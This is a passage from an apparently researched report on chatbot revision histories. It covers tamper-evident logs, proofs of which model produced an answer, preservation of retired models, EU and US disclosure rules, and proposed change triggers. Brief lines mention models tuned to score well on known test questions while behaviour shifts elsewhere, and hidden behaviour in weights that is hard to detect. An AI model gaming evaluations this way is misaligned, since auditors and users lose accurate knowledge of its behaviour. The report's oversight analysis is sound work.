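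$$R = H\big(H(h_1, h_2),\; H(h_3, h_4)\big)$$

where $h_1$ to $h_4$ are the hashes of the entries and $H$ hashes two values together. Suppose a company later rewrites entry 2 to make a bad update sound harmless. Then $h_2$ changes, and so does $R$.

To prove that entry 3 is in the log, the company supplies the entry, $h_4$ and $H(h_1, h_2)$. A reader hashes the entry, combines the result with the other two values and checks that the final hash is $R$. This inclusion proof takes two extra hashes for a log of four entries and only 20 for a log of a million. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which a 3 KB proof is enough for a log of 80 million events.

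A consistency proof uses a few hashes to show that today's log contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged and in the same order, with any new ones added at the end. A log with this property is append-only. The company can correct a mistake by adding an entry, but it can't alter the old one without detection.

All of this works only if somebody outside the company has saved the earlier roots. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) makes its guarantee conditional on exporting them. Without outside copies, a company could rewrite the whole log and calculate a new root. It could also keep two logs and show one to the regulator and the other to the public. Each log would look consistent by itself, but witnesses who compared the roots they had received would see that they differed. A university, a newspaper or a rival company could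 act as a witness, since it only has to store a short string of characters each day.

The same method works for entries that stay private, such as one about a secret filter. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) describes a system that publishes only the root. If a regulator asked about the filter two years later, the company could prove that it hadn't altered the entry.

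### Two logs already in use

Certificate Transparency protects the certificates that websites use to prove their identity to browsers. In 2011, intruders at the Dutch company DigiNotar issued false certificates that let someone impersonate Google and other sites. Companies that issue certificates now record them in public append-only logs, and browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject new certificates without evidence of logging. As *VCT* (2026) explains, outsiders can check that a certificate is in a log and that the log has only grown. Neither check proves that a certificate is legitimate, but a website's owner can search the logs for certificates they never requested.

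Apple keeps a similar log for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. It logs a fingerprint of each software release and publishes the software for researchers to inspect. An iPhone sends a request only to a server whose hardware attests that it is running a logged release. This proves which software handles the request, as long as Apple's hardware and the phone's own software work as described, but it doesn't show how the answers have changed.

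A signed log can't show that a company recorded everything. Certificate Transparency and Apple reduce that problem by having browsers and phones reject anything that isn't logged. A chatbot app could likewise reject answers from any server that couldn't prove its configuration was in the log. Then nobody could add a line to Grok's prompt without leaving an entry, although the entry might not explain why the line was added.

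A hash also does not make a model safe. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) lists the belief that it does as a common misconception and notes that even people with access to a model's weights have no generally effective way to find deliberately hidden behavior.

### What Replicate and Together AI already disclose

Two of the hosting companies Abraham and Bucknall studied show that parts of this are practical for models. One of them, Replicate, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available through its API. According to Abraham and Bucknall, a tester who notes the hash can later confirm that the served version is bit-for-bit identical to the one tested. They found nothing equivalent at any other company. The tester still has to trust Replicate to run the version that the hash identifies.

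A host can start with the right weights file and then compress it, so a hash of the original weights may not reveal the change. Together AI discloses the numerical format of each model, such as BF16, which uses 16 bits per number, or MXFP4, which uses about four. A good configuration record would include both the hash and the format.

### Proving which model wrote an answer

Cryptographic proofs could remove the need to trust the host. The company first publishes a commitment to its weights, which works like a hash. With each answer it can then supply a proof that those weights produced that answer from a given prompt. zkLLM, published in 2024, does this without revealing the weights, but slowly. Newer systems are much faster:

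| System | Model | Tokens proved per second | Size of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM | 13 billion weights | 2.6 | Under 200 kB |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 44 | 134.8 MiB |
| Attestable | Gemma 4 31B | 53 | 4.4–7.9 MiB |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion weights | 111 | 18.8 MB |

The figures for zkLLM and Attestable come from *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), and those for Sable and Anthropic's FlashProve come from *Sable* (Solberg, 2026). The systems ran on different chips and prove different things, so their speeds are only roughly comparable. For example, FlashProve by default checks one token after each stretch of 1,024, while Sable checks every token of a reply.

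Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, which adds 6.4 cents to a request of 4,096 tokens. That would be expensive for every conversation, but cheap for an audit. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes auditing a random sample. The company commits to a reference model and, with each answer, to a record of the model's scores, about 1 KB per token. It has to do this before it knows which answers the auditors will pick. If it secretly used a cheaper model for 1% of requests, and every check of such an answer exposed it, $n$ checks would catch at least one with a probability of

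$$1 - 0.99^n$$

which is 95% for 300 checks. At Sable's price, 300 proofs would cost about $19, though proofs for larger models would cost more.

The main drawback is that these proofs require exact arithmetic, and ordinary servers round their sums differently from one batch to the next. Sable therefore runs its proofs on a version of the model that uses only whole numbers. That version's top choice of token differs from the original's at 13.7% of positions. FlashProve's version differs from the original at 6.8% or 9.4% of positions, depending on the text. A company would have to give its users the whole-number version, or the proof would describe a slightly different model from the one they were using. FlashProve keeps a closed model's weights hidden, but Solberg warns that Sable would leak them after about 20,000 proofs.

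TOPLOC avoids the arithmetic problem by accepting an approximate match. The host stores a compact summary of the model's internal activity while it writes, about 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. An auditor with the same weights repeats the calculation and compares the results. This takes little enough computation for everyday use, but the auditor needs a copy of the weights, which companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't give out. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) proposes that the company reveal only the values along a path through the network. Committing to the whole calculation took 5.8 milliseconds, while zkLLM took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion weights. Checking so little of the calculation gives weaker assurance than a full proof.

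A proof covers only the model and the prompt it received. A router could still choose a different model for some users, and a filter could replace the answer afterward. To use proofs in a chat app, the company would also have to commit to its system prompt and log the rest of the configuration.

### Keeping old versions available

Saved answers can't replace an old model, because later researchers will want to ask it questions that nobody thought of at the time. OpenAI will shut down the first GPT-5 snapshot on December 11, 2026, and the last two GPT-4o snapshots on January 14, 2027. OpenAI says some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after a shutdown, but its retirement policy contains no promise to preserve weights.

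Some users want OpenAI to go further. On October 7, 2026, a supporter of GPT-4o proposed that OpenAI publish the retired model's weights as an archive, without its training data or methods, according to 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026). The campaigners mostly miss the model's personality, but publishing the weights would also let researchers rerun old tests indefinitely. OpenAI could not take the weights back, and anyone could run them without the company's safeguards.

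In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve, for at least as long as the company exists, the weights of every model it has publicly released. *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (Anthropic, 2025) explains that the company can't keep every model running because the cost rises roughly in line with the number of models. Storing the weights is cheap by comparison, and it could allow Anthropic to restore a model later. The promise doesn't give outsiders any right to use the models.

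Claude Opus 3 is so far the only exception to Anthropic's usual practice. Anthropic retired it on January 5, 2026, but kept it in the Claude app for paying users and offered API access on request. In *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, Anthropic says it intends to grant access liberally but does not commit to doing the same for other models. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on November 30, 2026, 14 months after the date in the model's name, and Opus 4.5 is due to follow on January 22. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to retired models for comparative studies and hopes to make past models public again "at some point".

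Even if the weights survive, researchers may not be able to repeat a test exactly. Many of the studies described earlier set the temperature to zero. Anthropic removed the temperature setting from the API version it released on October 21, 2026, and older versions reject any value but the default for Claude 4.7 and later models. Someone who tested an older Claude at temperature zero can't run the same test on a current one. To make old comparisons repeatable, a company would have to preserve the system prompt, the settings and the software that ran the model, as well as the weights.

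## What does the law require companies to record?

None of the main laws and official commitments on AI in Europe and the United States requires a company to publish a record of how its chatbot has changed. Several require documents about the model. One European code comes close to requiring a revision history, but the public can't read the record it requires.

| Rule | Does it cover prompts, filters and routing? | Does it require a record of changes? | Is the record public? |
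|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Mainly the model; more of the system for the most powerful models | Companies must keep documentation current; those that sign the Code also keep old versions | Mostly not |
| California's SB 53 | Mainly the model and its catastrophic risks | A new report when a model is "substantially modified" | Yes, with redactions |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same as California | Yes, with redactions |
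| US federal purchasing rules | Vendors may disclose the system prompt | No version-by-version history | No, the documents go to the agency |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Not mentioned in the published milestones | Not mentioned in the published milestones | Not mentioned in the published milestones |

### Europe's private revision history

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI models and for the systems built on them. ChatGPT is a system, and the models behind it are what the Act calls general-purpose AI models. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's text of July 2026, requires the provider of such a model to keep up-to-date documentation of how it trained and tested the model and what the tests found. The provider must show this documentation to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory body, on request, and must give separate information to companies that build the model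 into their own products. Most open-source models are exempt.

These duties began on August 2, 2025. A year later the Commission gained the power to enforce them, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). So far the AI Office has relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, as CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* reports.

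Companies have until August 2, 2027, to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. GPT-4o is one of those models, and OpenAI will have shut it down by then. The Act will therefore probably never require OpenAI to document the April 2025 version that flattered users.

The European Union's Code of Practice is a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. Companies that sign the *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) promise to update their documentation when there are "relevant changes", including new versions of the same model, and to keep the earlier documentation until 10 years after the model went on the market. A signatory that launches a model in December 2026 would have to keep every version of its documentation until December 2036. An official could compare these versions much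 as a reader compares two revisions of a Wikipedia article.

The official would have to ask for them, though. The European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, which companies can fill in to meet this commitment, shows who may see each item. Companies must offer business customers the items marked for them without being asked, but authorities have to request theirs and state the legal basis and purpose. The company then supplies the latest version, so someone investigating an old change would need to ask specifically for earlier ones. The Code only encourages companies to consider publishing any of this.

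Five of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have signed the whole Code: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and Cohere. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* doesn't list Meta, DeepSeek or AI21 as signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it hasn't promised under the Code to keep old documentation for 10 years, and it has to show in some other way that it meets the Act's transparency duties.

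The documentation mostly describes the model. The Commission's FAQ mentions the model's design, training data, computing power and energy use, but not system prompts, filters or routers. A company that edits its chatbot's prompt may therefore have nothing in the form to update. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations has "systemic risk". Providers of models with systemic risk must also describe, where applicable, how the surrounding software components fit together. That description could include a router or a filter, but it would not be a log of each change to them.

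### When does a changed model count as new?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, published in July 2025, define a model's lifecycle as beginning with its first large training run. Anything the same company does to the model afterward, such as fine-tuning it or compressing its weights, is part of that lifecycle. The law firm Orrick sums this up in *EU Commission* (2025) as "never a new model". The flattering GPT-4o and the version it replaced would therefore count as one model.

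This approach makes sense because companies develop models in many overlapping steps, so any line between one model and the next would be somewhat arbitrary. A company also can't escape its duties by calling an update minor, because it must keep the documentation current throughout the model's life. But no update by the original company, however large, requires a new set of documents. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

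The guidelines do set a numerical threshold for other companies that modify a model. Such a company becomes the provider of a new model if

$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

where $C$ is the amount of computation used in training. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ calculations, the modification would need more than 2 × 10²⁵. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently reach this level. Abraham and Bucknall point out that a test based on training says little about changes to the system around a model. A new line in a system prompt requires no training at all, so it could never reach the threshold, even if it changed the chatbot's answers to millions of people.

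### California and New York let companies define the threshold

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, counting any later fine-tuning by the developer. A developer must publish a report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report must give the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk. A developer can meet these requirements by publishing the information in a system card.

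The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a change is big enough to need a new report. A company that sets a high threshold will rarely have to report. It must still follow its own framework, and the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Only the state's attorney general can bring a case. Smaller frontier developers must publish reports but not a framework, so they don't have to explain their threshold.

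The reports also leave out most of the changes that users notice. A risk is "catastrophic" if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an attack with a biological weapon. A chatbot that began giving voters the wrong registration deadline would fall far short of that threshold. Developers may also redact trade secrets and security details, but they must keep the full text for five years and, as far as they safely can, describe what kind of material they removed and why.

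SB 53 is stricter about changes to the framework than about changes to the model. If a large developer makes a "material modification" to the framework, it must publish the new text and its reasons for the change within 30 days. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the law doesn't define this term either. The state will review some of the law's definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027, but the State of California's *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code* lists only "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer" for review.

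New York's RAISE Act will add little to this. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it to follow California's law closely, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its main additions are a 72-hour deadline for reporting safety incidents and a new oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, neither of which creates a history of ordinary updates.

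### Federal purchasing and the White House accord

The US government also sets terms as a customer. In December 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to obtain documents when they buy language models, including an acceptable-use policy and a model, system or data card. The executive order behind these rules lets a vendor show that it is open about a model's ideological leanings by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. Most of the other rules don't mention prompts. But the vendor gives the documents to the agency, so the public could not have used them to learn why America.gov's chatbot stopped answering a question about the 2020 election.

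The newest commitments are in an accord that six companies signed with President Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to make it binding.

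The White House announced the first deadlines on December 3, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to form internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by January 31, 2027. The only purpose the White House gave for the controls was to stop models from gaining access to computer systems in unexpected ways. It did not mention prompts, changelogs or publication. The standards could still require a log of changes, because an auditor can hardly check controls on a system without knowing when the system changed. Even then, the companies might show the log only to their auditors.

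### Why "substantial" is hard to define

Vague terms have some advantages over numerical thresholds. A threshold that made sense in 2025 could be useless by 2027, and companies could design their updates to stay just below it. But a separate California law defines one vague term with another, which doesn't help. It requires developers to document their training data again after a "substantial modification" to an AI service, defined as an update that materially changes how the service works or performs.

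The report under California's frontier law is due by the day of release, so companies must also decide whether a change needs one without yet knowing its effects. OpenAI expected its April 2025 update to be subtle, so it could have decided in good faith that no report was necessary. The law doesn't clearly require a company to revisit that decision when users discover larger effects than the company expected.

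Small changes can also add up, as they did over Usama and Qadir's four updates. Each update could fall below the threshold even if the total change was large, so it would be better to compare each version with the last one that had a full report.

Some rules avoid the problem by requiring audits on a fixed schedule. Since July 2023, New York City has required employers to get an independent bias audit of the AI tools they use in hiring, and employers can rely on each audit for up to a year. Facchini argues that this makes little sense when an outside company controls the model, because the model can change the day after the audit. Facchini proposes requiring a new audit whenever the model changes, and requiring providers to announce these changes and identify the exact version in every API response. Audits would then follow changes to the model, but someone would still have to decide which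 changes require a new one.

### Three triggers instead of one

Abraham and Bucknall propose replacing "material change" with three separate triggers, each with its own duty. The right-hand column below shows how each trigger applies to the line a company added to its system prompt in the invented entry about the German chancellor.

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the company must do | The chancellor line |
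|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large enough shift in benchmark scores, a significant change in refusals on a fixed set of safety questions, or a new dangerous ability | Repeat the full safety evaluation | No |
| Drift | A measurable shift in answers to a large set of prompts | Update the documentation | Probably not |
| Component | Any change to the prompt, filters, search, routing, tools, thinking time or tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) | Log and disclose the change within a fixed period | Yes |

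The component trigger works well here because every edit to the prompt requires an entry, so nobody has to decide whether the line is important. Most of the incidents described earlier would have required one, including those involving Grok, GPT-5.2's thinking time and Claude Code's length limit.

The drift trigger would probably miss the new line, because the line changed the answers to only two of the 1,000 questions, by 89 and 38 percentage points. Averaged over all the questions, that is a shift of about 0.13 points, too small to distinguish from noise. Testing each question separately would find both changes. Without such a test, the log would show the new line but not the error it caused about the past.

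Claude Code's length limit is a harder case because the 3% drop that Anthropic eventually measured would exceed a capability threshold of 2% but not one of 5%. Abraham and Bucknall call their thresholds illustrative and leave open how to set them.

The component trigger also needs limits. Anthropic's prompt for the Claude app includes the current date, so a rule applied literally would require a new entry every day. The log could record the fixed text and ignore fields that the software fills in automatically. The deadline also matters, because users of X noticed Grok's remarks about South Africa within hours. An entry 30 days later would have been too late to help those users, though it would have been useful to historians.

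A larger gap in the proposal is that its list of components doesn't include the model's weights. If a company retrains a model and the effects stay below the capability and drift thresholds, it may not have to disclose anything, although it would have to log even a punctuation change in the prompt. The flattering version of GPT-4o came from new weights, so disclosure would have depended on whether the drift test detected flattery. Adding weights to the list would close this gap, and a hash would be enough to show that they had changed.

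Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge that companies might also train their models to do well on the test questions while behavior changes elsewhere. They suggest rotating the questions or letting approved outsiders use secret ones. Their proposal applies mainly to models that companies run themselves, since anyone can download and alter an open-weight model.

### Declaring changes in advance

Abraham and Bucknall mention medical devices as an industry that already has formal rules for disclosing and reevaluating changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has faced a similar threshold problem, because makers of many kinds of device must normally seek new clearance for a change that could "significantly" affect safety or effectiveness, and that word is open to interpretation.

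In 2022 Congress gave makers another option, called a predetermined change control plan. When a company applies to sell a device, it can also describe the changes it expects to make later. For AI software, the FDA recommends that the plan cover the changes, how the company will develop and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again, as long as they pass the tests it promised. Any other change falls under the ordinary rule. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk AI systems that continue to learn after release.

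The main difference from the three triggers is that the company and the regulator agree on the tests before the company makes the change. A chatbot company could declare that it will sometimes add facts about new office-holders to the prompt, and will release each edit only if answers about earlier office-holders stay correct. The chancellor line would have failed that test. Routine edits would need only a log entry, and the company would no longer have to argue whether each was substantial.

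This approach is harder to apply to a chatbot than to a medical device. A program that looks for tumors in X-rays has one job, so its maker can say in advance what counts as getting worse. People use a chatbot for almost anything, and no plan could list every way an update might harm them. A plan would work best for narrow changes, such as corrections of fact, new filters and different thinking times. A plan for retraining GPT-4o in April 2025 would have listed the tests OpenAI already had. The flattering version did well on those tests, so it would probably have met the plan's terms.

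## Are the benefits for oversight worth the costs?

No law yet requires a public revision history, so a company or a legislature would have to decide that keeping one is worth the trouble. Whether it is worth it depends partly on who would use the history, because voters, programmers and judges would each need different information from it.

### People who rely on a chatbot

People who have acted on a chatbot's wrong answer may need to know about the error, but they have little reason to recheck an answer they believe. When chatbots got voting deadlines wrong in October 2026, a correction in a public revision history would have helped only the voters who looked for it. In *The Times They Are A-Changin’*, Tsoukaladelis, Kondracki and colleagues suggest a browser tool that warns readers of online news when an article they have read changes substantially. A chat app could do this more easily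 if it stores its users' conversations. After correcting a deadline or a drug dose, the company could alert the people whose saved chats contain the old answer, as a carmaker alerts owners to a recall.

Other people rely on a chatbot's manner, and there is direct evidence that updates upset some of them. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) describes a study in which Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School and colleagues analyzed 54,861 posts on Reddit forums about ChatGPT and Replika, a companion app. They compared the 30 days before and after a major update to each. In February 2023, Replika's maker removed erotic role-play after Italy's data protection authority raised concerns about risks to minors. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which was reportedly colder and less flattering than its predecessor.

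The share of negative posts rose from 13% to 38% for Replika and from 20% to 33% for ChatGPT. Users of both wrote that their chatbot felt "gone" or had become "someone else". Among the posts that expressed such loss, about 20% of those about Replika and 15% of those about ChatGPT also mentioned mental health, using terms such as "depressed" or "can't cope". De Freitas cautions that these terms aren't clinical assessments and that Reddit users are not typical of the public. The updates may also have prompted unhappy users to post more than contented ones, in which case the share of negative posts rose by more than the share of unhappy users.

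It is less clear that a revision history would have helped. OpenAI had advertised GPT-5 in advance, so ChatGPT users could have known the change was coming, and they still grieved. A record might have helped Replika's users more. Some adult subscribers took the sudden change as a romantic rejection, and they could have learned from an entry that everyone had lost the feature, and why. The study did not test whether such an explanation eases the loss.

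*“Death” of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) observes that users get no closure when an update or shutdown ends their relationship with a chatbot, and that no platform has deliberately designed an ending. *What Happens When an AI Companion “Dies”?*, a user's post on OpenAI's forum, summarizes a paper that recommends advance notice of model changes, gradual "sunset modes" and readable copies of old chats. A changelog could provide the notice if the company wrote the entry before the change. *Artificial Intelligence Discontinuation Effects (AI-DICE)* suggests that distress after suddenly losing an AI support service may also be a consumer protection issue, which would be a reason to require notice rather than leave it to the company.

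### Developers, researchers and auditors

When a program that reads a chatbot's output breaks overnight, its developer has to work out whether the program or a change by the provider caused the failure. A dated log of the provider's changes could save hours of searching. Even a log with no entry for that night would help, because the developer could then start with their own code.

Researchers often can't say exactly what they tested. *Large Language Models for Chatbot Health Advice Studies* reviewed 137 articles and found that 136 of them tested closed models and did not give enough information to identify the model. Some of this is carelessness. *Cross-sectional comparative evaluation of five large language model–driven chatbots* reports that a reporting standard called CHART now calls for researchers to identify the model and archive its responses. It also warns that the same chatbot name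 may refer to different models over time.

Even careful researchers can't meet that standard for a chat app unless the company discloses which snapshot the app is running. *Patient Facing AI Chatbots in Digital Orthodontic Education* put all its questions to ChatGPT and Gemini on May 1, 2026. It identified the chatbots only by app and subscription, such as the free version of ChatGPT, because the company might not disclose the underlying model. Four days later OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model that month. A dentist who read the study in June would have seen results from a model that was no longer ChatGPT's default.

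*A cross-sectional evaluation of large language model chatbot interfaces* tested GPT-5.5 Instant on questions about shingles, but warns readers not to treat the label in the app as a verified identifier. The warning was sensible because OpenAI updated GPT-5.5 Instant twice in its first seven weeks. If OpenAI published the dates and identifiers of the snapshots in its app, later researchers could match a dated test to a particular version. They could repeat the test only while that version was still available, but they could still tell whether two studies had tested the same version.

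Auditors need a public revision history because a chatbot can change after an audit, making their results out of date without their knowledge. Facchini advises organizations that use a provider's model to record which model answered each request, and to run a new audit after a retirement notice, a redirect or a change in the model's technical fingerprint. But these organizations can run a new audit in response to a change only if they know about it.

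A detailed entry could also shorten the new audit. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable from June 12 to July 1, 2026, and Anthropic brought it back with a new safety filter but the same weights. An auditor who had tested Fable before the break could start with the questions that the filter might block. If Anthropic had said only that it had improved Fable's safety, the auditor would have had to repeat the whole audit.

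### Courts and regulators

Suppose a voter sues because a chatbot gave them the wrong registration deadline on October 5. The best evidence is the voter's saved chat or the company's own copy of it. A public question panel can only show how the chatbot usually answered that day. If 30 of 100 recorded answers gave the wrong date, the voter's account is plausible. If none did, the voter could still be right, because an answer with a 3% chance of appearing will be missing from about one sample of 100 in 20:

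$$0.97^{100} \approx 0.05$$

At that rate, a chatbot that answered the question a million times would give about 30,000 wrong dates. So a court should not treat a panel result with no errors as proof that the company's chatbot never made the mistake.

The record would be more useful when two people remember different answers. The Reynolds Journalism Institute's *Dodging the Memory Hole 2016* describes this problem in online news, where readers can disagree about what a story said and all be right, because each saw a different version. A configuration record could show a court that the two people used different versions of the chatbot and what instructions each version had at the time.

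Regulators could use a public log to decide what to ask for. An official at the European AI Office can ask a company that signed the Code of Practice for old documentation, but the official first has to know that something changed. In California, the attorney general could compare a company's log with its own test for a "substantially modified" model. If the log listed several new sets of weights but the company had published no new report, they could ask why.

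### Money, delay and security

Abraham and Bucknall predict that companies will resist stricter disclosure rules because of compliance costs, greater exposure to audits and lost flexibility. Like these, most of the objections considered here are ones a company could reasonably make, rather than ones taken from company statements.

The direct costs look modest. A monthly panel of 1,000 questions would cost a few hundred to a few thousand dollars for each API. The Signal's *tracking changes to hold newsrooms accountable* reports that NewsDiffs, a website that saves successive versions of news articles and highlights the edits, took about five days to build. One of its creators spent a little time every few months fixing glitches. Chatbot answers need more attention than articles because someone has to decide whether each difference reflects a real change. A large company could publish changes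 to its prompts and settings automatically, but its staff would have to write the explanations and run the tests. This work would be a heavier burden for a small company with few users, so a legal requirement should probably start with the most widely used chatbots.

Delay would be a serious drawback if a company had to finish its paperwork before it could fix a dangerous fault. When OpenAI edited ChatGPT's prompt late on a Sunday night in April 2025 to reduce its flattery, waiting for a 1,000-question test would have prolonged the problem. The rule could let the company make the fix at once and complete the entry within a fixed period, as Abraham and Bucknall propose for changes to components. The software could record the time and the new text automatically, and staff could add the reason and test results later. The company would have to keep a copy of the faulty version for those tests.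 Some companies might call ordinary changes urgent to gain time, but they would gain little if the deadline were only a few days.

A detailed entry about a security fix could tell attackers where the weakness was. This is less dangerous for a chatbot than for software that people install, because the company can update its servers without waiting for users. But a fix may be incomplete or reach users in stages, and other services may still be running the old version. The company could first publish a general entry, such as "safety filter updated", with a hash of the full entry, and add the details once the risk had passed. Some details about filters may never be safe to publish, so a regulator or an approved auditor would have to check those.

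### Trade secrets

Lambda and Nebius AI have declined to share details of their changes with researchers. Companies have some good reasons for secrecy, since a rival could learn from an entry in a revision history how a company trains its models or which features it is testing.

How much a company would reveal depends on which part of the system it has to document. A hash of the weights reveals very little, and some companies already publish their system prompts or the numerical precision of their models. The most sensitive information is probably the reason for a change in a newly trained model, because it can involve the training data and reward signals. OpenAI discussed GPT-4o's reward signals only after a public failure. A rule requiring that much detail for every update would be much harder to defend than one requiring only the date, the component changed and a hash.

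### Tuned answers, false alarms and political pressure

If everyone knows the panel's questions, a company can train its chatbot to answer them well without improving anything else. Abraham and Bucknall propose rotating the questions or keeping them secret, but concede that this would only reduce the problem.

Rotation has its own drawback, since a new question has no past answers to compare with. One compromise would be to publish 500 questions and keep 500 secret, then replace 100 of the secret ones every three months and publish the retired questions with their past answers. Any two consecutive panels would still share 900 questions. If a chatbot improved on the published questions but not on the secret ones, that would be a sign that the company had tuned it for the published ones. The company would still receive the secret questions when the panel was run, so it might be able to pick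 them out of its ordinary traffic.

Tuning can help users. If a company makes sure its chatbot gives the right registration deadline because the question is on a public panel, voters benefit. But that improvement doesn't show that the chatbot has become more reliable about other deadlines.

People may also see a motive behind a change that happened by chance. A political answer that appears 52 times in 100 one week and 44 times the next is well within ordinary variation, but a reporter could present it as the company changing sides. The keeper of a revision history can show how much answers vary when the version hasn't changed, and can give the company a day or two to comment before publishing. Even a real change may not be deliberate, so an entry should list the cause as unknown unless the configuration record shows it, though some people will still quote the number without that caveat.

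A public panel would also give politicians a list of answers to complain about. An official who disliked one of them could press the company to change it, and a government that buys AI services could threaten to switch providers. Such pressure can have good results, as it did when state officials complained about Grok's ballot deadlines, but it can also lead a company to replace a true but unwelcome answer with a refusal. Companies face political pressure even without a record, and a record would make it easier to see when they had given in. Using several wordings and reporting groups of related questions would make it harder to single out one answer, but would not remove the risk.

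### Would anyone read it?

The OpenAI employee was reasonable to worry about exhausting people with small changes. Research on similar records suggests that ordinary readers would mostly ignore a revision history.

*Wikipedia usage survey results* reports on a 2016 survey in which people rated how often they look at the editing history of a Wikipedia page they are reading, from 1 (for every page) to 5 (never). A general American group averaged 4.35. Even people who read 26 or more articles a week averaged 3.92, close to "for very few pages". The American group had only 54 people, so the exact figure is uncertain, but most answers to questions about rarer habits like this one were "never".

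Readers' attention would probably also be uneven. *Quantifying Engagement with Citations on Wikipedia* (2020) estimates that about 83% of the articles readers opened during a four-week study had fewer than 300 views. If interest in a chatbot panel were similar, a few famous questions would get most of the visitors, and an error in an obscure answer could go unnoticed for months.

A record can still be useful even if only a few people read it closely. In 2015, the New York Times wrongly reported that Hillary Clinton was the target of an investigation. It changed the story online two hours later but did not add a correction for more than 12 hours. The Columbia Journalism Review directed readers to NewsDiffs for an exact account of how the story had changed. Most of the story's readers had probably never heard of NewsDiffs, but the newspaper's critics could use it to show what had happened.

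Clinical trial registries serve a similar purpose. Before a trial starts, its organizers register what they plan to measure, and the registry keeps later versions of the entry, so readers can check whether the goal changed after the trial began. *Completeness and Changes in Registered Data and Reporting Bias* examined 123 trials with recorded changes and found major ones in 31, mostly to the outcomes or the planned number of participants. Holst, Haslberger and colleagues (2023), in *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials*, studied repeated changes in trials at German university medical centers. In *Assessing selective outcome reporting in sleep disorder trials*, 51 of 54 trials had at least one substantive change to their outcomes, though many of those changes were clarifications and not necessarily signs of misconduct. The studies suggest that a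 public record makes changes visible but doesn't stop people from making them.

The volume of trivial changes is a bigger practical problem. Tsoukaladelis and colleagues followed 608,723 articles from 17 American and British news publishers over nine months and found that 27.39% changed after publication. In samples of 50 changed paragraphs from each publisher, an average of about 59% meant the same as before and about 10% had changed significantly. A reader who checked every edit would have to read roughly ten to find one that mattered.

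Publishers' notices did little to help readers find the important edits. Only 40.5% of the changed articles were marked as changed, usually with a vague tag such as "Updated". On average, fewer than 5% had an editor's note or another explicit correction. Eight of the publishers tagged all or nearly all their articles, so readers could not use the tag to tell which ones had changed. Poynter (2012) described a proposal by the journalist Scott Rosenberg that news organizations show readers every old version of a story. About ten years later, most publishers in the study were still not explaining their edits. This suggests that companies won't necessarily keep a good record of changes just because someone has shown them how.

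Software can do some of the work of sorting important changes from trivial ones. *Analysis of clinical trial registry entry histories* presents a program that downloads every version of a trial's entry and picks out the updates that changed its outcomes. It flags even a single added space, so a person still has to decide which changes matter. *WikiSTAR* (2026) summarizes a Wikipedia article's edit history. In a small trial, a journalist used it to study the article on vaccines and compared the experience to "guided reading", then opened the original edits to check the summaries. A chatbot's history could likewise give most readers a short list of important changes, with the full log available to anyone who wants to check the list. There is little evidence on how such a list would affect ordinary users. Even for news, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues leave the study of how readers react to notices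 of changes to future research.

### Old falsehoods and legal risk

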